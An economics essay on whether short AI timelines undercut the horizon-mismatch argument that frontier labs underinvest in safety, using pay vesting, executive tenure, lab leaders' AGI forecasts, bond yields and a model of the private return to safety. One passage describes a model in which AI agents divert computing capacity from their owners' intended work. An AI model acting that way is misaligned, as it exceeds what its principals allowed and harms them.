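# Short AI timelines and the horizon mismatch argument for underinvestment in AI safety

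## The horizon mismatch argument and the challenge from short timelines

The horizon mismatch argument is an economic explanation of why companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) might spend too little on safety. It applies above all to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, researching how to keep AI systems under human control, and security against theft. This work costs money today, but the worst disasters it could prevent may be many years away. By then, the investors and executives who set the budget may no longer have a stake in the outcome.

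How far off a disaster might be depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecast of that arrival is called a timeline, and the most useful timelines are probability distributions. Someone with a short timeline puts most of the probability within the next few years. The horizon mismatch argument looks weaker to that person, because today's investors and executives would still hold their stakes when the disaster happened.

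### The argument in premises

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. A company pays for safety work now.
2. The main benefit of that work is a catastrophe that does not happen, and this benefit comes years later.
3. By then, the people who decide on the spending will have sold their shares or left.
4. Therefore they spend too little on safety.

The third premise depends on the decision horizon, which is the time until a decision-maker sells, vests (gains full ownership of shares granted as pay), leaves or closes the fund. Gains and losses after that do not affect them. The horizon mismatch is the gap between the end of the decision horizon and the later date of the harm.

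The conclusion also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that today's share price does not reflect the distant loss. If buyers foresaw a disaster ten years away, they would pay less for the shares today, and an investor who planned to sell next year would lose money from the neglect of safety. The price may not reflect the loss because buyers do not know about it, or because each of them expects to sell to somebody else before the disaster.

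People who never leave also give less weight to distant outcomes. The discount rate measures how much less a person values a payoff for each year it is delayed. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, put the usual rate in macroeconomic models at around 5% a year, at which a loss of $100 in ten years counts as about $61 today. They also cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found a mean rate of about 33% a year for adults, though with very wide uncertainty. At that rate, the same loss counts as about $6. Leaving has a stronger effect than either rate because it reduces the weight on everything afterward to zero.

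### Carney's speech on climate change

The model case for the horizon mismatch argument comes from climate policy. In September 2015, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech to the insurers of Lloyd's of London titled *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015). He asked why the world was doing so little about climate change, and began with the standard answer in environmental economics, the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from taking more. The remedy for that problem lies in property rights and limits on supply. Carney called climate change a "Tragedy of the Horizon" instead, because its worst effects would come after the business cycle and the political cycle had turned, and after the period that central banks watch. He said the horizon for monetary policy was about two years, and for financial stability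 policy about a decade.

His remedy was disclosure, which addressed the unstated assumption about prices. If companies published their exposure to climate risk and climate policy, investors could mark down the exposed ones at once, and the market would "pull forward" its adjustment. Carney (2019), in *A New Horizon*, repeated the diagnosis with banks, investors and financial policymakers as the short-sighted parties. Carbon Tracker later marked an anniversary of the speech with *Carney's tragedy of the horizon and how to break it*, asking what could break the horizon or at least bring it closer to the present. A short AI timeline would bring the horizon closer without any policy.

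Carney's 2015 speech suggests that this might help less than one would hope, because a harm can come within the horizon after the cheaper remedies are gone. He said that climate risk depends on cumulative emissions, so early action costs less than late action, and warned that it might "already be too late" by the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability.

Climate losses had already reached insurers. Inflation-adjusted insured losses from weather had risen from around $10 billion a year in the 1980s to around $50 billion, so Carney counted insurers among those with the strongest incentives to understand and tackle the problem. But an insurer with one-year policies can also protect itself by raising prices or withdrawing cover, which shifts the losses onto others. In some extreme cases in the Caribbean, householders could not get private insurance, mortgage lending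 dried up and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods.

### The same reasoning about AI

Writers on AI tend to give the delay argument a sentence or two in a longer list of reasons for underinvestment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, says that a long lag between actions and consequences may lead market actors to underinvest systematically in reducing risk. It bases this on economic theory and concedes that empirical evidence is scarce. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention delay in a single phrase, writing that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". They give far more space to competition and to harms that fall on third parties.

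John Downer, who writes on catastrophic technologies such as nuclear power, gives a fuller version of the argument, which Trout quotes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Downer argues that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, because managers hold their posts for only a few years and corporate strategy must satisfy investors every quarter. Trout sees insurance as a partial remedy, because a premium turns a possible future loss into a cost this year.

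In frontier AI, however, Trout attributes "temporal mismatches" to the fight for market dominance, not to short tenures. The distortions he lists are costly safety research whose results rivals can use, a race for market share, a shared reputation that one accident could ruin, and overconfidence in a young industry. A lab whose managers all stayed for thirty years would still face at least the first three.

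### Too little for whom?

Arguments that a company spends too little on AI safety compare its spending with either the level that would be best for its owners or the level that would be best for everyone its choices affect.

Short-termism means giving up long-run value for results that come sooner than the owners as a whole would choose, so it is a failure by the owners' standard. *Chasing Contests* (2024), a paper on rivalry in research and development, describes the usual mechanism, in which investors judge managers by short-term revenue and the managers then overweight current earnings at the investors' long-term expense. An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. It opens a gap by the second standard, and can do so even if a company's owners are perfectly patient.

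A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the company $2 billion, the programme is worth $20 million to the owners, so they should want it. An executive who will leave before the disaster, and whose bonus depends on this year's profit, may cancel it anyway out of short-termism. Now suppose the disaster would cost the company $500 million and outsiders $50 billion. The programme is worth $5 million to the owners and $505 million to everyone together. The owners will refuse it even if the disaster is due next month and nobody plans to leave.

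An earlier date can therefore correct underinvestment caused by delay, but not underinvestment caused by externalities. This distinction is hard to see in Carney's climate example because the later costs fall on future generations, who are also outsiders. With a short AI timeline, costs can fall on outsiders without a long delay.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a similar pair of comparisons in a formal model where one company supplies a language model and several others compete to build products on it. Tsoy compares the resulting safety investment with the level that would maximise the industry's profit and the level that would maximise the market's welfare. (The industry's profit is not quite the same as the interests of one company's owners.) The supplier may fall short of both levels, which Tsoy attributes to its not being fully paid for the value its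 safety work creates, rather than to impatience. The competing companies generally invest more than the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

### The rival explanations

Many writers who think labs underinvest emphasize losses borne by others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables people to create non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and because it is immediate, short-termism would not lead a lab to discount it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that companies will keep favouring short-term advantage as long as they can pass the costs to society, and contrast AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, where liability and regulation make safety failures very expensive.

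The other rival explanation is racing. In a race, the first developer to arrive wins a prize, so each developer gains from speed and loses by pausing for safety. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that racers will rush even towards a catastrophe that would ruin them all, whatever their discount rates. OpenAI, in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". On that view, the pressure to neglect safety is greatest when advanced AI is near.

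### The challenge and three ways to read it

Short timelines challenge the argument's third premise. If transformative AI is three years away and could bring catastrophe, many of the executives will still be in their jobs and many of the investors will still hold their shares when it arrives. The first two premises still stand, but without the third the conclusion no longer follows. The labs' own forecasts are one reason to raise this objection. Grey and Segerie note that companies say they will reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, within the decade.

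The challenge from short timelines needs two qualifications. First, it applies only if the harm itself comes soon, and a catastrophe might follow the arrival of transformative AI by many years. Second, decision-makers must themselves expect the harm soon. An executive who expects it in 2050 will budget for 2050, even if forecasters expect it earlier.

The challenge is mostly implicit in the literature. Writers on the labs' incentives generally discuss externalities and racing without asking whether the delay still exists, and the word "short-termism" often refers to other problems. Padró, in *Artificial Intelligence Is a Golden Opportunity to Start Unwinding Short-Termism*, for instance, applies it to companies that neglect to train their workers for AI. Partly for this reason, three different conclusions from the challenge are easy to confuse.

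One reading is that short-termism never caused the underinvestment in AI safety. Tan comes closest to this position, since impatience plays no part in his result. The labs' finances also give it some support. When Trout wrote, the start-ups among the developers were not yet profitable, and forecasters expected losses to grow for those that train and run the leading chatbots. Investors who fund years of losses are not fixated on quarterly earnings. But investors who are willing to wait for a large gain may not care about a large loss, and they may hope to sell at a high price well before either arrives. If this reading is right, shorter timelines should leave safety spending roughly unchanged.

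A second conclusion is that short-termism did hold spending down and is now fading. This predicts that labs will spend more on safety as the expected date moves inside their decision-makers' horizons. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this view conditional support. It models two profit-maximising firms that share a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A higher hazard and a lower discount rate each make it easier for the firms to sustain pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Patience therefore matters in this race, unlike in Tan's. But the firms count only their own lost profits. Even if short-termism vanished, spending would rise towards the level best for owners and could remain far below the level best for everyone.

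Growiec and Prettner show how short-termism could also persist in another form, with the danger of extinction itself making people impatient. Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of dying individually and *M* the yearly risk of human extinction. A selfish person gives a benefit *t* years away the weight (1 − *m*)ᵗ(1 − *M*)ᵗ, which for small risks amounts to a discount rate of about *m* + *M*. People who care about their descendants can offset *m* by having children, but nothing offsets *M*. An extinction risk of 2% a year would alone reduce the value of a benefit ten years away to about 82%, and a risk of 10% would reduce it to about 35%.

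Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, which seems too strong as a general claim. Their formula takes the hazard as given, but safety spending is meant to lower it, and work that lowers this year's hazard brings a benefit this year. The incentive should weaken for slow projects, whose results may come after the danger does. Grey and Segerie make a similar practical point when they write that compressed timelines leave less time for careful safety work that might take years to produce results. A lab facing short timelines could raise its safety budget every year and still abandon its long-term research.

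## Decision horizons compared with expected arrival dates

The people who influence a frontier lab's budget have decision horizons ranging from about a year to more than a decade. In 2026 the leaders of the largest labs mostly predicted very capable AI within about three years. If these leaders are right, many of the people who influence the budget will still hold their stakes when it arrives. Forecasters outside the labs have given later dates, and bond yields in 2025 gave little sign that investors were confident of such a dramatic change.

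### How long investors, staff and executives stay

Venture capital funds, which back young companies in return for shares, have a fixed term in which the managers must buy stakes, sell them and return the proceeds to the fund's investors. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, describe the usual terms for private equity funds, which venture funds largely share. A fund lasts ten years, which the managers can extend by up to three, and they have about five years at the start to invest the money. The relevant horizon for a decision about safety is the time the fund has left. A fund that started in 2018 reaches its tenth year in 2028, while one that started in 2026 could hold shares until 2036, or 2039 with extensions.

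These fund terms set an upper limit on how long managers hold a stake, since they can sell earlier if the company lists on a stock exchange or another buyer appears. The terms also do not apply to every investor in a lab. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have bought large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic with their own money, so they have no fund to wind up.

Technology companies usually grant employees shares that vest over four years, and employees who leave within the first year get none. Companies often make further grants to retain people, which extends the horizon. At a private company, employees may have to wait for a stock market listing or a company-arranged sale to turn vested shares into cash. OpenAI arranged such a sale in October 2025, in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Employees who sell can keep working at the lab for years with much less money at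 stake.

Chief executives stay somewhat longer than a typical share grant takes to vest. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) found that large US companies replaced about 16.8% of their chief executives each year between 2000 and 2007, which implies an average tenure of just under six years. If the chance of leaving were the same every year, a chief executive would have a 58% chance of still being in the job after three years and 16% after ten. Founders are an exception. Demis Hassabis has led DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, since 2010, Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, and Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and controls most of its votes.

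Executives' pay has a much shorter horizon than their tenure. *Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn, Song and colleagues, 2014) measures how long executives wait, on average, for each dollar of a year's pay to become theirs. The wait is zero for salary and bonus, and the time until vesting for shares and options. Suppose an executive receives $1 million in cash and $3 million in shares that vest in four equal yearly instalments. The average wait for the shares is 2.5 years, so the duration of the whole package is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2.5) / 4, or about 1.9 years. The average duration was about 1.4 years for chief executives and 1.2 years for all executives in the sample. This measure understates the horizon of anyone who keeps their shares after vesting, as many founders do.

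### Evidence that horizons affect investment

These figures matter only if people with short horizons invest differently. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used the fact that drug trials measuring survival take much longer when patients live longer. A company may have an answer in a year or two when testing a drug for advanced cancer, but may have to wait a decade for early-stage cancer. Budish and colleagues counted about 12,000 trials for patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survive for five years, and about 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom do.

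To test whether the difference reflected greater medical need among the sickest patients or better scientific opportunities, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers. For these cancers, regulators often accept earlier signs of success, such as changes in blood counts, in place of survival. Trials can therefore be short even when patients live for a long time, and in these trials the bias against patients with better survival disappeared. The bias was also stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

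Budish and colleagues offer two explanations for this pattern. One is short-termism. The other is that companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years of protection from competitors. Even a perfectly patient company would avoid such projects for that reason. The study is therefore strong evidence that private research avoids long delays, but weaker evidence that impatient investors or managers are the cause.

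*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) comes closer to isolating managers' own horizons. It compares companies by how much of the chief executive's equity was about to vest. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. Companies with more equity about to vest increased their investment by less. In a 2013 working paper version, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vesting equity reduced the growth of research and development spending by 0.11% of the company's assets, or 37% of the average growth in that spending. Chief executives with more equity about to vest were also more likely to narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, which suggests that they were trimming investment to support the share price just before they could sell.

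Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Much of an AI lab's safety work is discretionary in the same sense.

Barrot (2017), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, found that venture funds with more of their life left chose younger, earlier-stage companies. Those companies went on to add more patents than companies backed by funds nearer their end, though part of the difference may come from the kinds of companies each fund chose. The result still matters for labs because it concerns start-up investors rather than shareholders of large listed companies.

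Investors' horizons can affect companies even when managers would prefer to be patient. *The short-termism trap*, by Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, presents a theoretical model of how this happens. Companies benefit when well-informed investors trade their shares, because an accurate price helps a board reward managers for good decisions. But many of those investors, such as hedge funds, need to show results quickly, so a company can attract them by choosing projects that pay off sooner. The supply of informed investors is limited, so each company that attracts more of them leaves fewer for the others, which then choose shorter projects too. In the worst case, the companies lose everything they gained by listing on the stock market.

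Dow and colleagues think longer vesting periods would help only in part, because the pressure starts with investors. Their model also implies that some companies should stay private to escape it. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very large on private money, which should have protected them from this particular pressure, though not from investors who plan to sell when the companies go public.

### The case that corporate short-termism is overstated

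Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism does much damage to American companies as a whole. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have made the charge since around 1980. If they had been right, companies that neglected the future in the 1980s should have had poor profits by the 2010s, but profits were near record highs as a share of the economy. Venture funds should also have earned exceptional returns by financing the long-term projects that listed companies passed over, but they did not after the boom of the 1990s. High share prices relative to earnings also count against the charge, since investors who cared only about the next few quarters would not pay for profits decades away.

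Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, reaches a similar conclusion in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' spending on research and development has risen, and some of the most valuable, including Amazon and Alphabet, reached that position by investing heavily for years before the returns came. Roe also argues that people blame short-termism for harms such as pollution, which are really externalities.

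These arguments concern the economy as a whole, so they are compatible with the narrower effects that Budish and colleagues and Edmans and colleagues found. But they make it harder to assume that AI labs neglect safety because their owners are impatient. For example, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Meta's free cash flow had fallen by 91% and its share price by 10%, while Zuckerberg was still describing what he expected in five years' time. Some shareholders evidently disliked the wait, but Zuckerberg could ignore them because he held most of the votes.

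### What the labs' leaders said in 2026

The earliest date comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who told reporters in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman as leaving it to readers to judge whether Astra qualified. The technology writer M.G. Siegler treats the announcement largely as marketing. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, though it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

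Others at OpenAI seem to have had a higher threshold in mind. Three days after Brockman's announcement, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that the company's executives thought it was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was vaguer about dates. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, but that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

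Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can do anything a person can do through a computer and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that such a system could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it is likely to arrive if the scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably with more computing power, hold for another year or two. He has also argued for slowing down to gain time for safety work (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

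Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, after giving a range of three to five earlier in the year, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Other outlets report different earlier figures. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes a demanding test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Brockman and Hassabis can therefore disagree by years about when AGI arrives while agreeing about what today's models can do.

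Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) explains that he meant systems able to outperform the best humans in virtually every field. Wang was responding to an Anthropic researcher's announcement that he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Wang gave no date for superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg's forecast that billions of people would have a personal AI agent within five years is about product adoption, and is consistent with either a short or a long timeline.

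Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has made the most specific predictions and has the clearest record of missing them. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares this with his April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he extended the claim to all fields and the date to the end of 2027 or 2028. His longer-range forecast has slipped too. In 2024 he thought AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in five years, or 2029. *Elon Musk* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that in July 2026 he again said about five years, or 2031.

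Amodei's predicted date, by contrast, has not changed. Kanchwala cites remarks from January 2025 in which Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. In January 2026 he estimated one to two years, which also gives 2027 to 2028. An executive has more reason to plan around a forecast whose date stays fixed than one whose date keeps getting later, though consistency does not make Amodei right.

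These definitions all describe what an AI system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy. Amodei comes closest to connecting the two when he compares AI with the industrial revolution, which reshaped every economic and social issue. Even a system that met his definition would need time to change how factories, hospitals and governments work, so the leaders' dates are better read as early estimates for transformative AI.

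### Forecasts from outside the labs

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, became known for a scenario with dates similar to those of the lab leaders. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues describe how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027 and become superhuman in general around the end of that year. They offered this as a plausible story, and their own median forecasts were somewhat later. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress had been slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

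*Shrinking AGI timelines* (Todd, 2025) reports that in December 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively put a 25% chance on AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Four years earlier, their average estimate was that AGI was about fifty years away. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires some skill at robotics, so a system confined to a computer would not meet it.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 published researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Such a large gap between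 answers to two similar questions suggests that many respondents did not have settled views. The median date for the first question was also 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey.

All of these forecasts predate the models and mathematical proofs of 2026, and forecasters who have followed those results may well give earlier dates now. The researchers' forecast of 2047 is the most out of date because the survey took place before AI agents could do much useful work on their own.

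### What investors expect

Investors seldom publish their timelines, which are hard to infer from the price of a lab's shares. A high price might mean that buyers expect transformative AI, or only that they expect the lab to sell a lot of software. OpenAI has warned investors that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI, and has advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Many invested anyway, but they may have either accepted the warning or ignored it.

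Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, propose a different test, which relies on long-term interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they would lend only at a higher rate. A simplified version of the relationship is

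*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *M*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer, and *M* is the yearly risk of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 10% after ten years, average growth over the next thirty years would be about 7.3%, and a thirty-year bond would have to pay about 8.3%.

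Actual yields have been nowhere near that. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5%. Chow and colleagues argued in an early 2023 essay that markets were not pricing in a high probability of transformative AI within the next thirty years, though they left open the possibility that the markets were wrong. They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

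The test is much better at detecting certainty than a moderate probability. On the same assumptions, a 25% chance of the jump in growth would raise the thirty-year yield from 3% to only about 3.7%. Savers care most about the future in which they stay relatively poor, because that is when they will need the bond, so the chance of a rich future has little effect on its price. A difference of 0.7 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy. The yields of 2025 are therefore hard to reconcile with investors being convinced of an economic explosion, but they are compatible with investors thinking one has a reasonable chance.

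*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by examining changes in US bond yields, instead of their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's simple model, this means investors expected slower consumption growth than before, or saw less chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance. But the evidence covers only a few dozen weeks of bond trading, when other news could also have moved yields, and some releases may have disappointed investors who had expected something better.

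Bond yields would also not reflect some of what the lab leaders predict. Sanders quotes Altman as saying that GDP may fall even as people's quality of life rises a lot, and inflation-protected bonds are tied to official price statistics, which may not capture such gains. Bond buyers also don't decide how much a lab spends on safety. People who choose to fund labs probably expect transformative AI sooner than the average pension fund does.

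### Where the horizons and the dates overlap

The table compares each horizon, counted from the end of 2026, with three forecasts: Hassabis's range for AGI, Kokotajlo's estimate from late 2025, and the median from the 2023 survey of researchers.

| Decision-maker | Horizon ends | Hassabis: 2028–2029 | Kokotajlo: around 2030 | Survey: 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, by average pay duration (1.4 years) | mid-2028 | Just outside | Outside | Outside |
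| Venture fund started in 2018 | 2028, or 2031 if extended | Inside if extended | Inside if extended | Outside |
| Employee with a new four-year share grant | end of 2030 | Inside | Borderline | Outside |
| Chief executive, by average tenure (just under 6 years) | late 2032 | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Venture fund started in 2026 | 2036, or 2039 if extended | Inside | Inside | Outside |

If AGI arrived when the labs expect, most of these people would still be in their positions. How much that changes their incentives depends on how likely they think those dates are. A single date does not show the wide range of possible arrival times. The Metaculus forecast put half of the probability after 2031, so an employee with a new stock grant who believed it would think AGI would probably arrive after their last shares had vested.

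Decision-makers may also plan around different arrival dates from the ones they state. A lab leader who predicts AGI within three years attracts money, staff and attention, and suffers little if the prediction proves wrong, as Musk's record shows. Heavy spending on data centres is more convincing evidence of belief because a mistake would be expensive, but expecting strong demand for chatbots and coding tools would be enough to justify it. Better evidence would be a choice that is worthwhile only if transformative AI comes soon, such as an executive accepting a pay package tied to safety over the next three years.

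Harm may come before or after the technology itself. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. Amodei thinks AI already endangers computer security, expects biological risks to follow soon, and thinks serious risks from AI acting on its own may come not long after. Musk allows for a longer delay. He said in July 2026 that humans might lose control of AI within the next ten years, according to *إيلون ماسك* (2026) in the Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad. If AGI came in 2029 and the loss of control in 2036, a chief executive of average tenure would have left by then, and today's four-year grants would have vested long before. Shareholders would also have had seven years to sell, probably at very high prices.

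## How much a nearer date raises the private return to safety

The most that a self-interested decision-maker should pay for a piece of safety work is the product of four numbers:

private return = Δ*p* × *L* × *s* × *w*

Here Δ*p* is how much the work reduces the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the total loss if the catastrophe happens, *s* is the share of that loss the decision-maker bears, and *w* is the horizon weight, the fraction of a future loss that counts today. A nearer date mainly raises *w*, so its effect on the budget depends on the size of the other three terms.

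### The horizon weight

For harm *t* years away, the horizon weight is

*w*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*) × *S*(*t*)

where *r* is the discount rate and *S*(*t*) is the chance that the decision-maker still holds their stake. If the chance of leaving or selling is the same every year and the average stay is τ years, then *S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/τ).

This illustration uses a discount rate of 3% a year and an average stay of seven years, a little longer than the average tenure of a chief executive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes almost the same discount rate for competing labs, 0.25% a month. For harm in 20 years, discounting leaves 55% of the loss, and the chance of still holding the stake is about 6%. Multiplying these gives a weight of about 0.03. For harm in three years, discounting leaves 91% of the loss and the chance of still holding the stake is 65%, so the weight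 is about 0.60. Moving the harm from 20 years away to three raises the weight about nineteenfold.

The chance of still holding the stake when the harm occurs increases elevenfold and accounts for most of that rise. The discounting factor increases only 1.7 times. Only this smaller increase applies to investors who never sell or whose selling price already reflects the loss. An executive whose whole stake is unvested pay, with an average wait of 1.4 years, is at the other extreme. If we treat that wait as the average stay, even harm in three years gets a weight of only about 0.11.

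Forecasts rarely move by 17 years at once. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. If the expected date of harm also moved a year and a half closer, the weight in the illustration would rise by about 30%.

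### A company worth $1 trillion

Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, and a safety programme would lower its probability by one percentage point. Before adjusting for time, the programme is worth $10 billion to the owners. The horizon weight reduces this to about $0.3 billion if the harm is 20 years away, and to about $6 billion if it is three years away. The nearer date would therefore turn a programme that cost $2 billion from a clear loss into a clear gain, without any new law or change in the owners' motives.

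The assumed size of the company is realistic. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that value, the programme would be worth more than $10 billion to shareholders if the harm were three years away. But a listing makes it easier for shareholders to sell, which could shorten the average time they hold their shares.

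This is the strongest version of the optimistic case about short timelines. It requires the owners to believe both the risk and the date, and to expect the programme to work. It also leaves out any delay the programme causes, although in a race a month's delay can matter more to the company than the money.

Shareholders must also believe that their own decisions affect the risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a model in which investors do not. AI agents in the model divert computing capacity from the work their owners want, and the total amount diverted raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Each investor accounts for the possible loss when valuing AI capacity, but takes its probability as given because each is too small to change it.

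For such an investor Δ*p* is zero, so a larger horizon weight does not raise the private return to safety. A nearer catastrophe would make the shares less attractive without giving the investor a reason to demand more safety work. All the firms in Pinter's model are tiny, whereas a frontier lab can affect the risk considerably, so the assumption that Δ*p* is zero fits a lab's small shareholders better than its chief executive.

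### When outsiders bear most of the loss

The example so far assumes that the company's owners bear the whole loss. Now suppose that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion in total, of which the owners would still lose $1 trillion, so that *s* is 1%. Their share is small because they can lose no more than their stake in the company. The programme is worth the same to them as before, but it is worth far more to society. Society does not leave or sell, so its weight includes only the 3% discount rate. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about $549 billion to society if the harm is 20 years away and $914 billion if it is three years away.

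The owners' valuation rises from about 0.06% to about 0.65% of the value to everyone. But the dollar gap between the two widens from $549 billion to $908 billion, because a nearer date also makes prevention more valuable to outsiders. Even owners who never sold and did not discount the future would value the programme at only $10 billion.

Agreement among the labs would help only a little. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Gan compares racing with a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out losses to anyone else. If three labs worth $1 trillion each counted one another's losses, and harm were three years away, the programme would be worth about $18 billion to them, or 2% of its value to everyone.

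The gap in actual spending may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because safety work probably has diminishing returns. Suppose safety work could remove at most five percentage points of risk, and each $1 billion removed just under a tenth of what remained of those five points. If the harm were 20 years away, the owners would spend nothing, because even the first $1 billion would be worth only about $150 million to them. If it were three years away, they would spend about $11 billion and remove two-thirds of the avoidable risk. The best amount for everyone would be about $61 billion.

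On these assumptions, a nearer date raises the owners' safety spending from nothing to nearly a fifth of the social benchmark, a much better result than 0.65%. But they would still leave about 1.7 percentage points of avoidable risk, an expected loss of about $1.7 trillion. Spending another $50 billion would remove nearly all of that risk.

### Higher discount rates and uncertain dates

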